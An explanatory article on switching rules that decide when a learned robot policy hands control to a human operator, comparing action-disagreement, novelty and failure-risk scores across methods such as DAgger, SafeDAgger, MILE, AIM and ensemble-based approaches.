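# When a learned robot policy should hand control to a human: action disagreement and failure risk

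## The policy, the operator and the rule that switches between them

A learned robot policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes what a robot observes and returns the robot's next action. Policies of this kind can steer cars, open drawers and plug in cables, but they still fail often enough that many systems keep a human operator at hand. The operator can take the controls, usually from a distance, get the robot out of trouble and give the controls back. A switching rule settles at each step which of the two is in control. (Research papers often call the rule a gate, and the operator a supervisor or an expert.)

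In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a simulated robot arm has to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The *state* is the situation at one moment, which in this task means the angles of the arm's joints and the position and tilt of the ring. An *action* is one small command, such as moving the gripper a little, turning it, or closing it. The policy maps states to actions. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, which ends when the ring is on the cylinder or the 175-step time limit is reached.

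### Why a copied policy drifts

Many robot policies are trained by imitation learning. An operator performs the task repeatedly while a computer records each state and the operator's action, and a network then learns to reproduce those actions. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, the same method used to train a network to label photographs.

A robot's action helps determine the next state, whereas a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. If the policy moves the gripper slightly too far left, the next state is slightly unlike the demonstrations, so the policy is a little less reliable there and its next error is likely to be bigger. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches when it runs is called distribution shift. On the ring task, the policy that Hoque and colleagues trained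 by behaviour cloning alone succeeded in 24 of 100 trials.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the standard worst case. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in the states the operator visits, and an episode lasts T steps. If errors had no effect on later states, the expected number of errors would be Tε. But one error can take the policy into states the demonstrations don't cover, where it may err at every remaining step. The first error can happen at any of the T steps, with probability ε at each, and can lead to up to T errors in total, so the expected number can reach T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the expected number rises from one error to as many as 100, which is an error at every step.

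More demonstrations of the same kind may not improve a learned policy. Ross and colleagues recorded a person driving a kart in a video game, on a track the kart could fall off, and trained a simple controller on the laps. Adding more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and included few examples of recovering from mistakes. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the controller had no examples of what to do when right up against one, and it often got stuck there.

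The worst case is even worse for robots. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions are continuous (a steering angle, say, as opposed to a chess move), the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the robot's physics damp out small disturbances and the demonstrator acts smoothly. Their main result covers smooth policies that choose one action at a time from the current state. Many current policies instead predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out without looking again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that chunking prevents the exponential growth when the robot is stable by itself, and that adding noise to the motion during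 demonstrations can prevent it when the robot is not. Neither remedy needs the operator to come back and correct the policy. Both guarantees assume that episodes start from a fixed range of situations, so they may not cover a moved shelf or a new object.

### DAgger, and the trouble with labelling from the armchair

Ross and colleagues developed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to address drift, and many later methods have names based on it. The operator first demonstrates the task, and a policy learns from the recordings. The policy then runs, and for every state it visits, the operator supplies the action he or she would have taken. The new state-action pairs join the earlier data, and a new policy trains on all of it. After several rounds, the data cover the states that the policy's mistakes lead to. In the kart game, with one lap per round, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15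 rounds.

The guarantee also improves, from T²ε to roughly uTε, with ε now measured on the states the policy itself visits. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the operator acts from then on. A kart that drifts can get back to the middle of the track within a few steps, so u is small. If one mistake ruins the episode, u can be as large as T, which brings the guarantee back to roughly T²ε.

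In its simplest form, DAgger has a practical fault when the operator is a person. It asks for actions that the robot never carries out, so the person gets no feedback on them. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Policies trained on 60 demonstrations given with a game controller succeeded about 60% of the time. When the students gave only 20 such demonstrations and then used a mouse to label half-speed videos of 40 attempts by the robot, the policies succeeded about 40% of the time.

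Five of the students later tried to use the labelling interface to reproduce the controls they had applied by hand. Their labels had a correlation with the original controls of 0.60 for rotation but only 0.22 for forward and backward movement, which is very low for people trying to match their own behaviour. Bad labels probably do not explain the whole gap in success, since the robot's failed attempts also led into states that required harder manoeuvres.

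DAgger can also run the operator's action at a random fraction of the steps. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this creates a different problem for a human driver, because control switches back and forth, the vehicle seems to respond late, and the driver starts to steer differently to compensate.

### Who decides when to switch

Kelly and colleagues addressed this by giving the operator undivided control for whole stretches. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives until the operator judges the situation unsafe. The operator then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control, and only the actions from those stretches are added to the training data. The team tested this on a real car weaving between simulated obstacles. The driver took over by turning the wheel and gave control back by pressing a button. Over five obstacle layouts, the resulting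 policy had no collisions and never left the road. A DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and a behaviour-cloned policy had one collision and six departures. These counts are small, but HG-DAgger also did better in simulation.

The method is still in use. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applied it to several robots that share one policy and used a filter to reduce the influence of the hesitant or abrupt actions around each takeover.

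Human gating demands constant attention and good timing, and people are not especially good at either. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The quality of the robot's current action barely differed between moments when people stepped in and moments when they did not. People stepped in when progress had stalled for a while, and their corrections were worse on average than ordinary human demonstrations. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, saw people supervising a driving simulator fail to intervene, wait to see whether the car would recover, or take over too late to prevent a crash.

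Late takeovers also make the training data worse. A driver who grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree teaches the policy to avoid trees, but perhaps nothing about staying on the road. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated humanoid, using a program in place of the human expert and equal amounts of data. Policies trained on late takeovers had about three times the termination rate of policies trained on prompt ones.

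Under robot-gated control, the operator doesn't have to watch the robot. The robot computes a score and calls for help when the score crosses a threshold. SafeDAgger, for example, calls when it predicts a large gap between the robot's action and the operator's. The operator can do other work or look after several robots, but has to accept interruptions and take over each situation midway. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) points out that the robot has to call early enough to prevent the failure and selectively enough to limit the operator's effort. Much of the research on switching rules is about the conflict between these two demands.

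A system can also work without a gate. *BlenDAgger* (2026) uses a form of shared autonomy, blending the operator's corrections with the policy's actions while both act.

### The parts of a switching rule

A robot-gated rule needs a numerical score and a threshold. The robot computes the score from the current state and often from the action it is about to take. When the score crosses the threshold, the robot hands control to the operator. Most rules also have a condition for returning control to the robot. If the system is still learning, a further stage retrains the policy on what the operator did.

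HG-DAgger is a simple example of the first two parts, because Kelly and colleagues also used the driver's takeovers to build an automatic warning. They trained several networks for the same job and used the spread of their outputs, which they call doubt, as the score. They logged the doubt each time the driver took over and averaged the last quarter of those values to get a threshold. Simulated runs that started in states below the threshold had one-twelfth the collision rate of runs that started above it. Tripling the threshold made the warning map show dangerous parts of the road as safe, and cutting it to a third made the map show safe parts as dangerous.

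*AutoIntervene* (2026) describes a system that monitors the policy, hands control to the operator, and returns it once the camera view and the policy's proposed actions pass calibrated checks. The system then retrains the policy on the operator's segments and redeploys it. In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the operator keeps control until the episode ends.

### Three things a score can measure

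Designers have built scores for three quantities. Action disagreement is a distance between the policy's action and the operator's. Novelty is how much the current state differs from the training data. Failure risk is the estimated probability that the policy will not complete the task from the current state without help.

It is tempting to treat these as three routes to the same answer. The ring and the cylinder show why they can come apart.

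| Situation | Would the operator act differently? | Is the state unfamiliar? | Will the robot fail alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper carries the ring through open air by a roundabout path | Yes, clearly | No | No |
| The ring has wedged against the side of the cylinder, as in many earlier attempts | By a few millimetres | No | Probably |
| The ring lies flat in a corner where no demonstration began | No | Yes | Probably not |

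The ring in the corner and the exact answers are hypothetical, but the other two rows follow an argument by Hoque and colleagues. A large disagreement does no harm while the gripper moves through free space, but even a small one can cause failure when the task demands precision. Novelty is also an imperfect sign of risk. The hard parts of this task are grasping the ring and placing it over the cylinder. Every episode that gets far enough includes both, so the policy can be thoroughly familiar with them and still fail.

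A rule based only on disagreement would call the operator for the roundabout path and might not call for the wedged ring. A rule based only on novelty would call the operator for the ring in the corner but not for the wedged ring. Failure risk gives the right answer in all three rows if the estimate is accurate, but the robot has to learn that estimate from data, and it has none for the corner. Disagreement is also hard to measure because the operator is not acting while the policy is in control. The robot has to predict either the operator's action or the size of the disagreement, which it can measure directly only after a handover.

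### Help in training and help in deployment

During training, a handover rescues the episode and supplies data for the next policy. In deployment, the rescue may be all that matters, but some systems also collect training data there. In Sirius, a system Wan and colleagues describe, operators take over at difficult moments during real use, and the next policy update uses the recordings.

When a handover should happen depends on its purpose. Zhao and colleagues tried six fixed takeover times on a simulated drawer task, with an automated expert and the same number of expert actions in each training set. The retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over at the very start, and 78% when it took over at step 80. In deployment, an immediate takeover would only have wasted some of the operator's time. In training, it also filled the data with things the policy could already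 do. If the expert takes over too late, the recording may begin after the part that the policy needed to learn.

### Counting a rule's mistakes

One can measure how often a rule is right by letting the policy run without help and recording when the rule would have called the operator. The policy must run without help because once an operator steps in, nobody can tell whether the robot would have failed. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 such episodes.

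| | Robot fails alone | Robot succeeds alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule calls for help | 160 | 80 (false alarms) | 240 |
| Rule does not call | 40 (missed failures) | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A false alarm is a call in an episode that would have succeeded anyway. A missed failure is a failure without a call. *Precision* is the share of calls the operator needed to answer, here 160 out of 240, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of failures the rule caught, 160 out of 200, or 80%. A looser threshold produces more calls, which can only raise recall and usually lowers precision. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare scores by the area under the precision-recall curve, a single figure that covers all thresholds.

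Precision also depends on how good the policy is. Suppose retraining cuts the failures from 200 to 50, while the rule still catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successes. The rule now makes 40 useful calls and 95 false ones, so precision drops to about 30%. The rule is no worse than before, but the operator will find most of its calls unnecessary.

None of these counts measures whether a call for help came in time to be useful. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, their method produced the best retrained policy in 13 of 15 settings. On one cube-stacking task, its score separated failures from successes perfectly, with an area under the curve of 100%, but the policy trained on its handovers succeeded only 67% of the time. The policy trained with a crude stand-in for a human supervisor, which took over only when a preset failure condition was met, succeeded 76%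 of the time.

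## Predicting how far the robot's action is from the operator's

Action disagreement is usually the squared distance between two actions:

d(s) = ‖aᵣ − aₒ‖²

Here s is the current state, aᵣ is the action the policy proposes, and aₒ is the action the operator would take. The disagreement is the sum of the squared differences between the components of the two actions. If the policy would set a steering wheel to 0.30 and the operator would set it to 0.22, on a scale from −1 to 1, the disagreement is 0.08², or 0.0064.

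While the policy is in control, the operator supplies no action aₒ, so the robot has to predict the disagreement, or at least whether it exceeds some limit, from its own observations.

### SafeDAgger

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained an extra network to make this prediction. Their policy drove a car in TORCS, a racing simulator, using images from a front-facing camera. The method, SafeDAgger, goes like this:

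1. The policy learns by behaviour cloning from recordings of an expert driving.
2. The expert drives again to produce a separate set of recordings. The policy proposes a steering angle for each frame, and the computer works out the squared distance to the expert's angle. (The distance ignores braking.)
3. Each frame gets a label: 0 (unsafe) if the distance is above a threshold τ, and 1 (safe) otherwise.
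4. A safety network learns to predict the label without access to the expert's action.
5. The car drives with both networks running. At each step the policy steers if the safety network's output is "safe", and the expert steers if it is "unsafe".
6. Only the frames flagged unsafe join the training data, with the expert's actions as labels. Both networks train again, and the process goes back to step 5.

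The separate recordings in step 2 matter because a policy makes smaller errors on frames it has trained on than on new ones. A safety network trained only on the policy's training frames would learn to predict that the policy is nearly always right. Zhang and Cho trained theirs on both sets and later used the flagged frames to train both networks, so the separate recordings probably help less with each round.

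The safety network outputs a probability p that a frame is safe. Training minimises binary cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a safe frame and −ln(1 − p) for an unsafe one. This loss is largest for confident mistakes. For an unsafe frame, it is about 2.3 when p = 0.9 and about 0.1 when p = 0.1.

Zhang and Cho set τ to 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05. At that threshold, 77.70% of the initial training frames counted as safe. A network that labeled every frame safe would be right more than three quarters of the time, so accuracy is a poor test of the predictor. The frames that the trained network scored highest and lowest suggest that it responded to other cars and sharp curves.

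The car trained on seven tracks and then drove up to three laps on each of three others. The policy from step 1 did not drive well by itself. With the switch on, it drove perfectly, and the expert steered 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly without help. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly on the same number of training frames. It also queried the expert about up to 390,000 frames per round, whereas SafeDAgger kept between 10,000 and 30,000. Zhang and Cho's 2017 version of the work, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, reports that DAgger made up to 39 times as many queries.

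The "expert" was a rule-based controller that read the positions and speeds of the cars directly from the simulator. It followed its lane, changed lanes to pass a slower car, or braked. Such a controller can take control for a thirtieth of a second and give it back, which no person can do, so the 7% and 11% are figures for an ideal operator. In an extra run, Zhang and Cho trained the safety network to predict disagreement one second ahead, which would give a person some warning, and saw a similar trend.

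### MILE: a model of why people step in

In SafeDAgger, the designer chooses the threshold. An alternative is to try to learn the rules that human supervisors already use for stepping in. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) points out that an operator who does not intervene also provides information, because the operator presumably thought the robot was doing well enough.

An operator usually can't see the robot's next action in advance and has to rely on an expectation of what the robot will do. MILE gives the probability of an intervention as

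P(intervene) = Φ( Q(s, aₒ) − E[Q(s, aᵣ)] − c )

Q(s, a) estimates the value of action a in state s, meaning how well the task will go after it. The middle term is the average value of the actions the operator expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. This is a probit model, so Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, with zero giving 50%.

Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator's action is worth 5 and the effort c is 1. If the jar is glass, the robot's expected action might be worth 2, and the probability of an intervention is Φ(2), or 98%. If the jar is plastic, the robot's action might be worth 4.5, and the probability is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. The robot's action is equally far from the operator's in both cases, so a rule based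 on d(s) would treat the jars alike.

The robot doesn't know Q, but the model gets round this with an assumption: the operator chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q). The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π(a | s) − ln π(a′ | s)

where π is the operator's policy. The robot can learn π from recordings. But the meaning of the score has changed. It now measures how much less likely the operator would be to choose the robot's action, so a harmless action that the operator rarely takes looks like a bad one.

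Training jointly fits the policy network and a second network that predicts what the operator expects the robot to do. Half of the loss is the cross-entropy for predicting whether the operator intervened at each step. The other half decreases as the policy assigns higher probability to the operator's corrections.

On a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a hole, the policy reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each. Ten people then supervised the same task and intervened in about 30–40% of steps. MILE predicted their interventions better than either a constant guess of "no intervention" or an ordinary classifier trained on earlier rounds. The simulated tests are weaker evidence, because the simulated operators stepped in according to MILE's own formula. The cost c also needed tuning for each task, from 3 to 150. Korkmaz and Bıyık used the model only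 to train the policy. The operator watched throughout and decided when to step in, so the results do not show how well the model would decide when to hand over control.

There is also reason to doubt that people follow this kind of rule. Teegavarapu and colleagues, who found that takeovers follow stalled progress, proposed a model in which an intervention becomes more likely when the value of the current state exceeds the value k steps earlier by less than a set limit. Tests using this model in place of people ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real participants. Tests using a model based on the quality of the current action matched the participants' results less well. However, the values came from a fully trained reference policy, which a robot that still needs help doesn't have. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that MILE uses only the current state, so it doesn't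 account for operators who wait to see what happens.

### AIM: a learned score that calls for help

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) built a switch for handing control to a human. Their method, AIM, learns a "proxy Q-function" whose value is high when an expert would probably step in. The name is confusing because a high Q-value normally means that things are going well.

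AIM starts from the states in which the expert acted. In each one, the expert's action aₒ gets a target of −1. The current policy's action aᵣ gets a target of +1 if it is far from the expert's, and no target if it is close:

L₁ = average of (Q(s, aₒ) + 1)² + average of f · (Q(s, aᵣ) − 1)²

The factor f is 1 if ‖aᵣ − aₒ‖² is above a limit ε, and 0 otherwise. As the policy improves, fewer of its actions get the +1 target, and the scores drop.

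This loss says nothing about states in which the expert has not acted, so AIM adds another:

L₂ = average of (Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′))²

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all possible next actions a′, and γ is 0.99. The score for each step is trained on the score for the next, which is called bootstrapping. If a state has a score of 1, the target is 0.99 one step earlier and about 0.82 twenty steps earlier. The score can therefore rise before the robot does anything wrong. Taking the maximum also makes the score cautious, because the target is calculated as if the robot's next action will be the one most in need of correction. Training minimises L₁ + L₂.

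The robot calls for help when its score is above the 95th percentile of the scores for stored states from its own driving. This threshold doesn't guarantee that requests fade as the policy improves, as Cai and colleagues say they do, because 5% of the stored states are above it however good the policy is. Requests fade only if the robot's new states score lower than its old ones. They did fade on a simple test road with traffic cones and a roadblock, where AIM asked for help only near the obstacles after 2,000 training steps and not at all after 4,000. Once the expert is in control, the robot can measure the disagreement directly, and AIM, like the earlier LazyDAgger, uses that to decide when to return control.

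The main tests used two simulators. In MetaDrive, a car had to reach its destination through heavy traffic on roads it had not trained on. In MiniGrid, an agent had to find its way through rooms and doors on a grid, using four discrete actions. In both, a trained neural network played the expert instead of a person. The MetaDrive expert was trained by reinforcement learning for 20 million steps. Each method could use at most 2,000 steps of the expert's time. One of the methods compared was ThriftyDAgger, which, according to Wan and colleagues, asks for help, up to a set limit, in unfamiliar states or when failure is likely.

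| | MetaDrive: success | MetaDrive: expert's share of training steps | MiniGrid: success | MiniGrid: expert's share of training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 84% | – | 78% | – |
| AIM | 82% | 24% | 63% | 9% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 21% | 42% | 27% |

In MiniGrid, AIM did better than ThriftyDAgger with about 400 expert steps, against ThriftyDAgger's 2,000. In MetaDrive the two used about the same amount of help, so AIM's gain must have come from where it triggered help, or from what the policy learned there.

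Most of that gain seems to depend on looking ahead. When Cai and colleagues removed L₂, AIM's success rate in MetaDrive fell to 57%, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's. In this test, predicting disagreement at the current step worked no better than using novelty and risk.

The comparison also favours AIM because AIM trains on the same rule that the expert followed. In the first two episodes, the expert decided when to step in, and it did so whenever the squared distance was above ε. The experiment therefore shows that AIM can learn a distance rule its designers wrote, which is much easier than learning why a person takes the controls.

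### Where distance misleads

d(s) may be the wrong quantity to predict, even if the prediction is perfect. In the invented example below, a robot arm moves a gripper, and each action is a movement in millimetres.

| Situation | Operator would move | Robot moves | Squared distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open air | 20 forward | 20 forward, 10 up | 100 | Harmless detour |
| About to grasp a ring | 5 down | 5 down, 2 sideways | 4 | Misses the ring |
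| Post ahead, robot takes the other side | 10 forward, 10 left | 10 forward, 10 right | 400 | Gets past safely |
| Post ahead, robot goes straight on | 10 forward, 10 left | 10 forward | 100 | Hits the post |

No threshold on the distance separates the failures from the successes in these four cases. A threshold low enough to flag the missed grasp, such as 3, flags all four. A threshold of 200 flags only the robot that gets past the post safely. The detour and the collision have the same distance, so no function of the distance alone can distinguish them.

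The first two rows show the free-space objection, which Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) raised against SafeDAgger in *EnsembleDAgger*. They argued that a single τ is too strict when the robot is far from danger and too loose when it is close. They tested the rule on a simulated pendulum that the policy had to balance upright, and gave the rule the expert's true action at every step so that prediction errors could not affect the result. The rule still let the policy act in scattered states where the policy and the expert agreed by chance.

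Real robot data show why the grasp is so hard for a distance rule. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language-action models, large policies that take images and a written instruction and output robot actions. On tasks such as inserting a plug, the movements in each step were large and varied in free space but shrank almost to zero during contact, where success depended on corrections of less than a millimetre. If both the right action and the wrong one are tiny, the distance between them must be tiny too. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this. It describes the physically possible actions during contact as a thin tube within the space of all actions, so a small deviation can leave it.

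*Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) tested how much error a robot can tolerate by adding random noise to every movement and rotation of a simulated arm that otherwise worked well. With a noise level of 0.07, the success rate hardly changed on any of three tasks. At 0.30, it fell to 64.3% for lifting a cube, 17.3% for moving a can and 2.7% for fitting a square nut over a peg. These differences are between whole tasks, whereas the free-space objection is about moments within one task, so they support the objection only indirectly. Random noise also partly cancels out from step to step, so a policy that keeps erring in the same direction may do more damage even if its average error is the same size.

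The rows with the post illustrate the two-routes objection. Menda and colleagues assume that the expert mostly does a task one way, which they say is a common assumption in imitation learning. Human operators often break this assumption. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared people's corrections with what the robot's final policy would have done in the same states. The two often differed, although both succeeded about 70–80% of the time and the final policy's actions were at least as valuable. One explanation is that the people and the policy had settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A distance rule would have called for help when the robot didn't need it.

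AIM has the same weakness. In MiniGrid, f is 1 whenever the two actions differ. An agent that needs to turn around can turn left twice or right twice, but if the expert turns left, a right turn counts as a mistake.

### How far the repairs go

One repair is to weight the distance, so that errors in some components count for more than others:

d(s) = Σ wᵢ (aᵣ,ᵢ − aₒ,ᵢ)²

*Beyond Reconstruction* supports this to a degree, since rotation noise did more harm than movement noise of similar size. But fixed weights can't distinguish open air from a grasp, so the weights have to depend on the state. If errors near the ring count a hundred times as much, the missed grasp in the table scores 400 and the detour still scores 100, and a threshold of 200 separates them. Setting such weights requires knowing where precision matters, which is most of what one would need to estimate failure risk directly.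 Menda and colleagues tried tightening the permitted distance as the policy's uncertainty grew, but settled for a simpler rule with one limit on the distance and another on the spread of an ensemble's outputs. No choice of weights helps with the post, because going left and going right are different actions.

Comparing the robot's action with the whole range of things the operator might do works better there, and MILE's log-probabilities make this possible. Suppose the operator passes the post on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Going right is then as likely as going left, so a robot that goes right gets a log-probability difference of zero. Going straight into the post might have a probability of one in a thousand, which gives a much higher score of ln 0.5 − ln 0.001, or about 6.2. This works only if the recordings contain both routes and the network can represent both.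 If the operator always went left, the recordings contain no evidence that going right is fine. The free-space problem also remains, because a harmless detour that the operator would almost never take gets the same high score as the collision.

Another option is to compare action chunks instead of single steps. If the robot rises by 10 mm and then comes back down, while the operator would have gone straight, the two are in the same place after two steps. Comparing the end points removes that false alarm. If the chunk is long enough to reach beyond the post, the left and right routes also end in the same place. But so does a straight line through the post, if the end point is calculated only by adding up the commanded movements. To distinguish the routes around the post from the one through it, the robot has to predict what its actions will do.

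*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) takes a step in that direction by having the robot ask for physical corrections only when its policy can't produce any behaviour that fits the task, whatever the exact movements are. On a cup pick-and-place task, the operator's intervention rate was 0.06, compared with 0.16 for EnsembleDAgger, which in this test called for help when an ensemble's outputs disagreed. On a block-insertion task, the rates were 0.05 and 0.26. With HG-DAgger, where people decided for themselves when to intervene, the rate was 0.10 on the cup task and 0.06 on the block task. The robot clearly asked for less help than with EnsembleDAgger, but that comparison was with ensemble spread and not with a predicted distance to the operator. A low intervention rate is also only good if the robot isn't missing failures.

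The most direct fix is to add an estimate of failure risk, as ThriftyDAgger does. Zhang and Cho noticed that their safety network was already close to one. They wrote that its output would be the value of the state if the robot earned a reward of 1 for acting exactly like the expert and 0 otherwise. Both objections apply to that reward, because acting like the expert is not the same as succeeding. A risk estimate trained on whether the task succeeded could get all four rows of the table right. AIM's L₂ does not provide such an estimate, because it accounts for future disagreement rather than future failure.

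All of these repairs still depend on a network's predictions, which may be wrong in states unlike the training data. SafeDAgger is especially prone to this problem because its safety network takes its input from the last convolutional layer of the policy network rather than directly from the camera image. If the policy network hasn't learned to detect some kind of obstacle, that input may contain no information about it, and the safety network may predict that the policy is safe to continue.

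## Detecting states the policy does not know

A novelty score is meant to detect unfamiliar states, where a prediction of disagreement may be wrong. It doesn't require states to be labeled safe or unsafe beforehand. Many novelty scores measure how much the policy's output varies rather than measuring the state itself, on the assumption that the output varies most where training data is missing.

### Missing data and varied demonstrations

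A policy's output can vary for two reasons. In the post example, operators go left half the time and right half the time, so the next demonstration could go either way no matter how many they record. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the data and doesn't shrink as data accumulates. If someone moves the post to a part of the table that no demonstration covers, uncertainty about what to do there is epistemic. It comes from missing data, and a few demonstrations in the new place would reduce it.

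Usually, only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to distrust the policy. At the familiar post, both routes work, so the policy will succeed with either one. Training did not determine what the policy would do at the moved post, so it may do anything there.

The rule has exceptions. A policy that can output only the average of left and right will drive into the familiar post. Sensor noise is also aleatoric, and enough of it can make a good policy fail. More demonstrations wouldn't fix either problem, but they would reduce the policy's uncertainty about the moved post. A good novelty score should therefore be high at the moved post and low at the familiar one.

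### Dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Engineers normally leave all the units on when they use the finished network. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, kept switching units off while the policy ran. They passed the same observation through the network N times, with different units off each time, and got N slightly different actions. These should cluster in familiar states and scatter in unfamiliar ones. The rule is based on the share of them that land near the expert's action:

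p̂ = (number of the N actions within distance τ of aₒ) / N

The policy keeps control and carries out the average of the N actions if p̂, the fraction of those actions within a distance τ of the expert's, is at least p. In one experiment, τ was 0.3 and p was 0.6, so at least 60% of the actions had to fall within 0.3 of the expert's.

That experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a trained network as the expert. When the policy and the expert shared control under this rule, the runner did about as well as when the expert had sole control. This was still true after Menda and colleagues added noise to the policy's observations, but the noise lowered the score under shared control with ordinary DAgger and with a plain distance rule.

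At run time, the rule requires N passes through one network. A bigger drawback is that it needs the expert's action at every step, so a human expert could never look away. The designer also has to choose what fraction of the units to switch off. If the fraction is zero, the N actions are identical and the rule becomes a plain distance rule. Menda and colleagues recommend a fraction that reflects both missing data and randomness in the environment, so the scatter of the actions mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

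### Ensembles

Menda and colleagues switched to ensembles for EnsembleDAgger. They had fitted several models to eight points on a curve and compared them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Judged by eye, the ensembles resembled the Gaussian process more closely than the dropout network did.

An ensemble here is K networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Training pulls their outputs together where there is data, and nothing does so elsewhere. The usual score is the variance of their actions:

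ā = (a₁ + … + a_K) / K

u(s) = (‖a₁ − ā‖² + … + ‖a_K − ā‖²) / K

Here is an invented example with three networks. Each action has two parts, a forward and a sideways movement of the gripper in millimetres.

| | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (4, 1) | (4, 7) |
| Network 2 | (5, 2) | (10, −5) |
| Network 3 | (6, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Average action ā | (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Squared distances from ā | 1, 1, 2 | 37, 61, 16 |
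| Variance u(s) | 4/3 ≈ 1.3 | 114/3 = 38 |

The average action is the same in both states. If the operator would move (5, 3) in either, the squared distance to the operator's action is 4 in both, so a distance rule can't separate them. A variance limit of 5, for example, lets the policy act in the familiar state and hands control to the operator in the unfamiliar one.

*CubeDAgger* (2025) uses the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, in its version of the rule. In the unfamiliar state, the standard deviation is 3.7 mm forward and 4.9 mm sideways. Keeping the parts of the action separate is useful when one is a movement and another is a rotation, because their units differ.

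The robot can compute the variance without the expert, so EnsembleDAgger can check its variance limit first. It needs the expert's action to check its distance limit, but can ask for it only if the variance is low. In the pendulum test, the variance limit kept the policy close to states in the training data, which the distance limit had failed to do. On HalfCheetah, the variance limit alone also produced better policies than the distance limit alone, for the same loss of performance during shared control between the policy and the expert.

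The compute needed to train and run an ensemble grows in proportion to its size, K. Menda and colleagues used ten small networks for the pendulum and five for HalfCheetah. Five copies of a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters would be much harder to run.

Ensemble variance does not reliably detect unfamiliar states when demonstrations diverge. In *Diff-DAgger*, Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) trained ensembles on a simple navigation task with two routes around a circle to the goal. Where the routes split, some networks chose one and some the other, so the variance was high even though the demonstrations covered that place well. When policies output action chunks, the difference between the networks' actions also grows along the chunk.

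### Calls for help on a surgical robot

Most of these tests took place in simulation, with a program as the expert. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) tried ensemble variance on a real da Vinci research robot, with people taking over by remote control. The robot had to pull a piece of meat into a target shape. Its policy took in the tissue's current shape from a depth camera, the target shape and the point where the gripper held the tissue, and it output a movement and a rotation. The ensemble's five networks were trained only on 11,566 simulated manipulations of a soft box.

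On chicken muscle, with a good grip and a simple target shape, the ensemble succeeded in 20 of 20 trials. With a bad grip, an unusual piece of tissue or a target with several stages (such as a fold), it succeeded in 1 of 15. A dropout version of the policy failed all 10 of its trials, though all were easy. It switched off 25% to 75% of the units in the last layer, compared with 5% in DropoutDAgger's HalfCheetah test, so those settings may be at fault, rather than dropout in general.

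The variance itself hardly separated successes from failures. What did separate them was the change in variance after the first step:

change = u(after one step) − u(at the start)

As the tissue began to move towards the target, the variance tended to fall sharply in successful trials and less in failed ones. Thompson and colleagues compared the two groups using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the position part of the action, the divergence was 0.36 for the variance itself and 3.1 for the change in variance. They used 30 trials to set a threshold of −0.310 for the change, so the robot called a person to finish the task if the variance fell by less than 0.310.

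They tested the threshold on 20 new trials with chicken and 20 with beef, without adjusting it for the beef.

| | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 10 of 11 | 3 of 9 |
| Beef | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Both | 19 of 21 | 4 of 19 |

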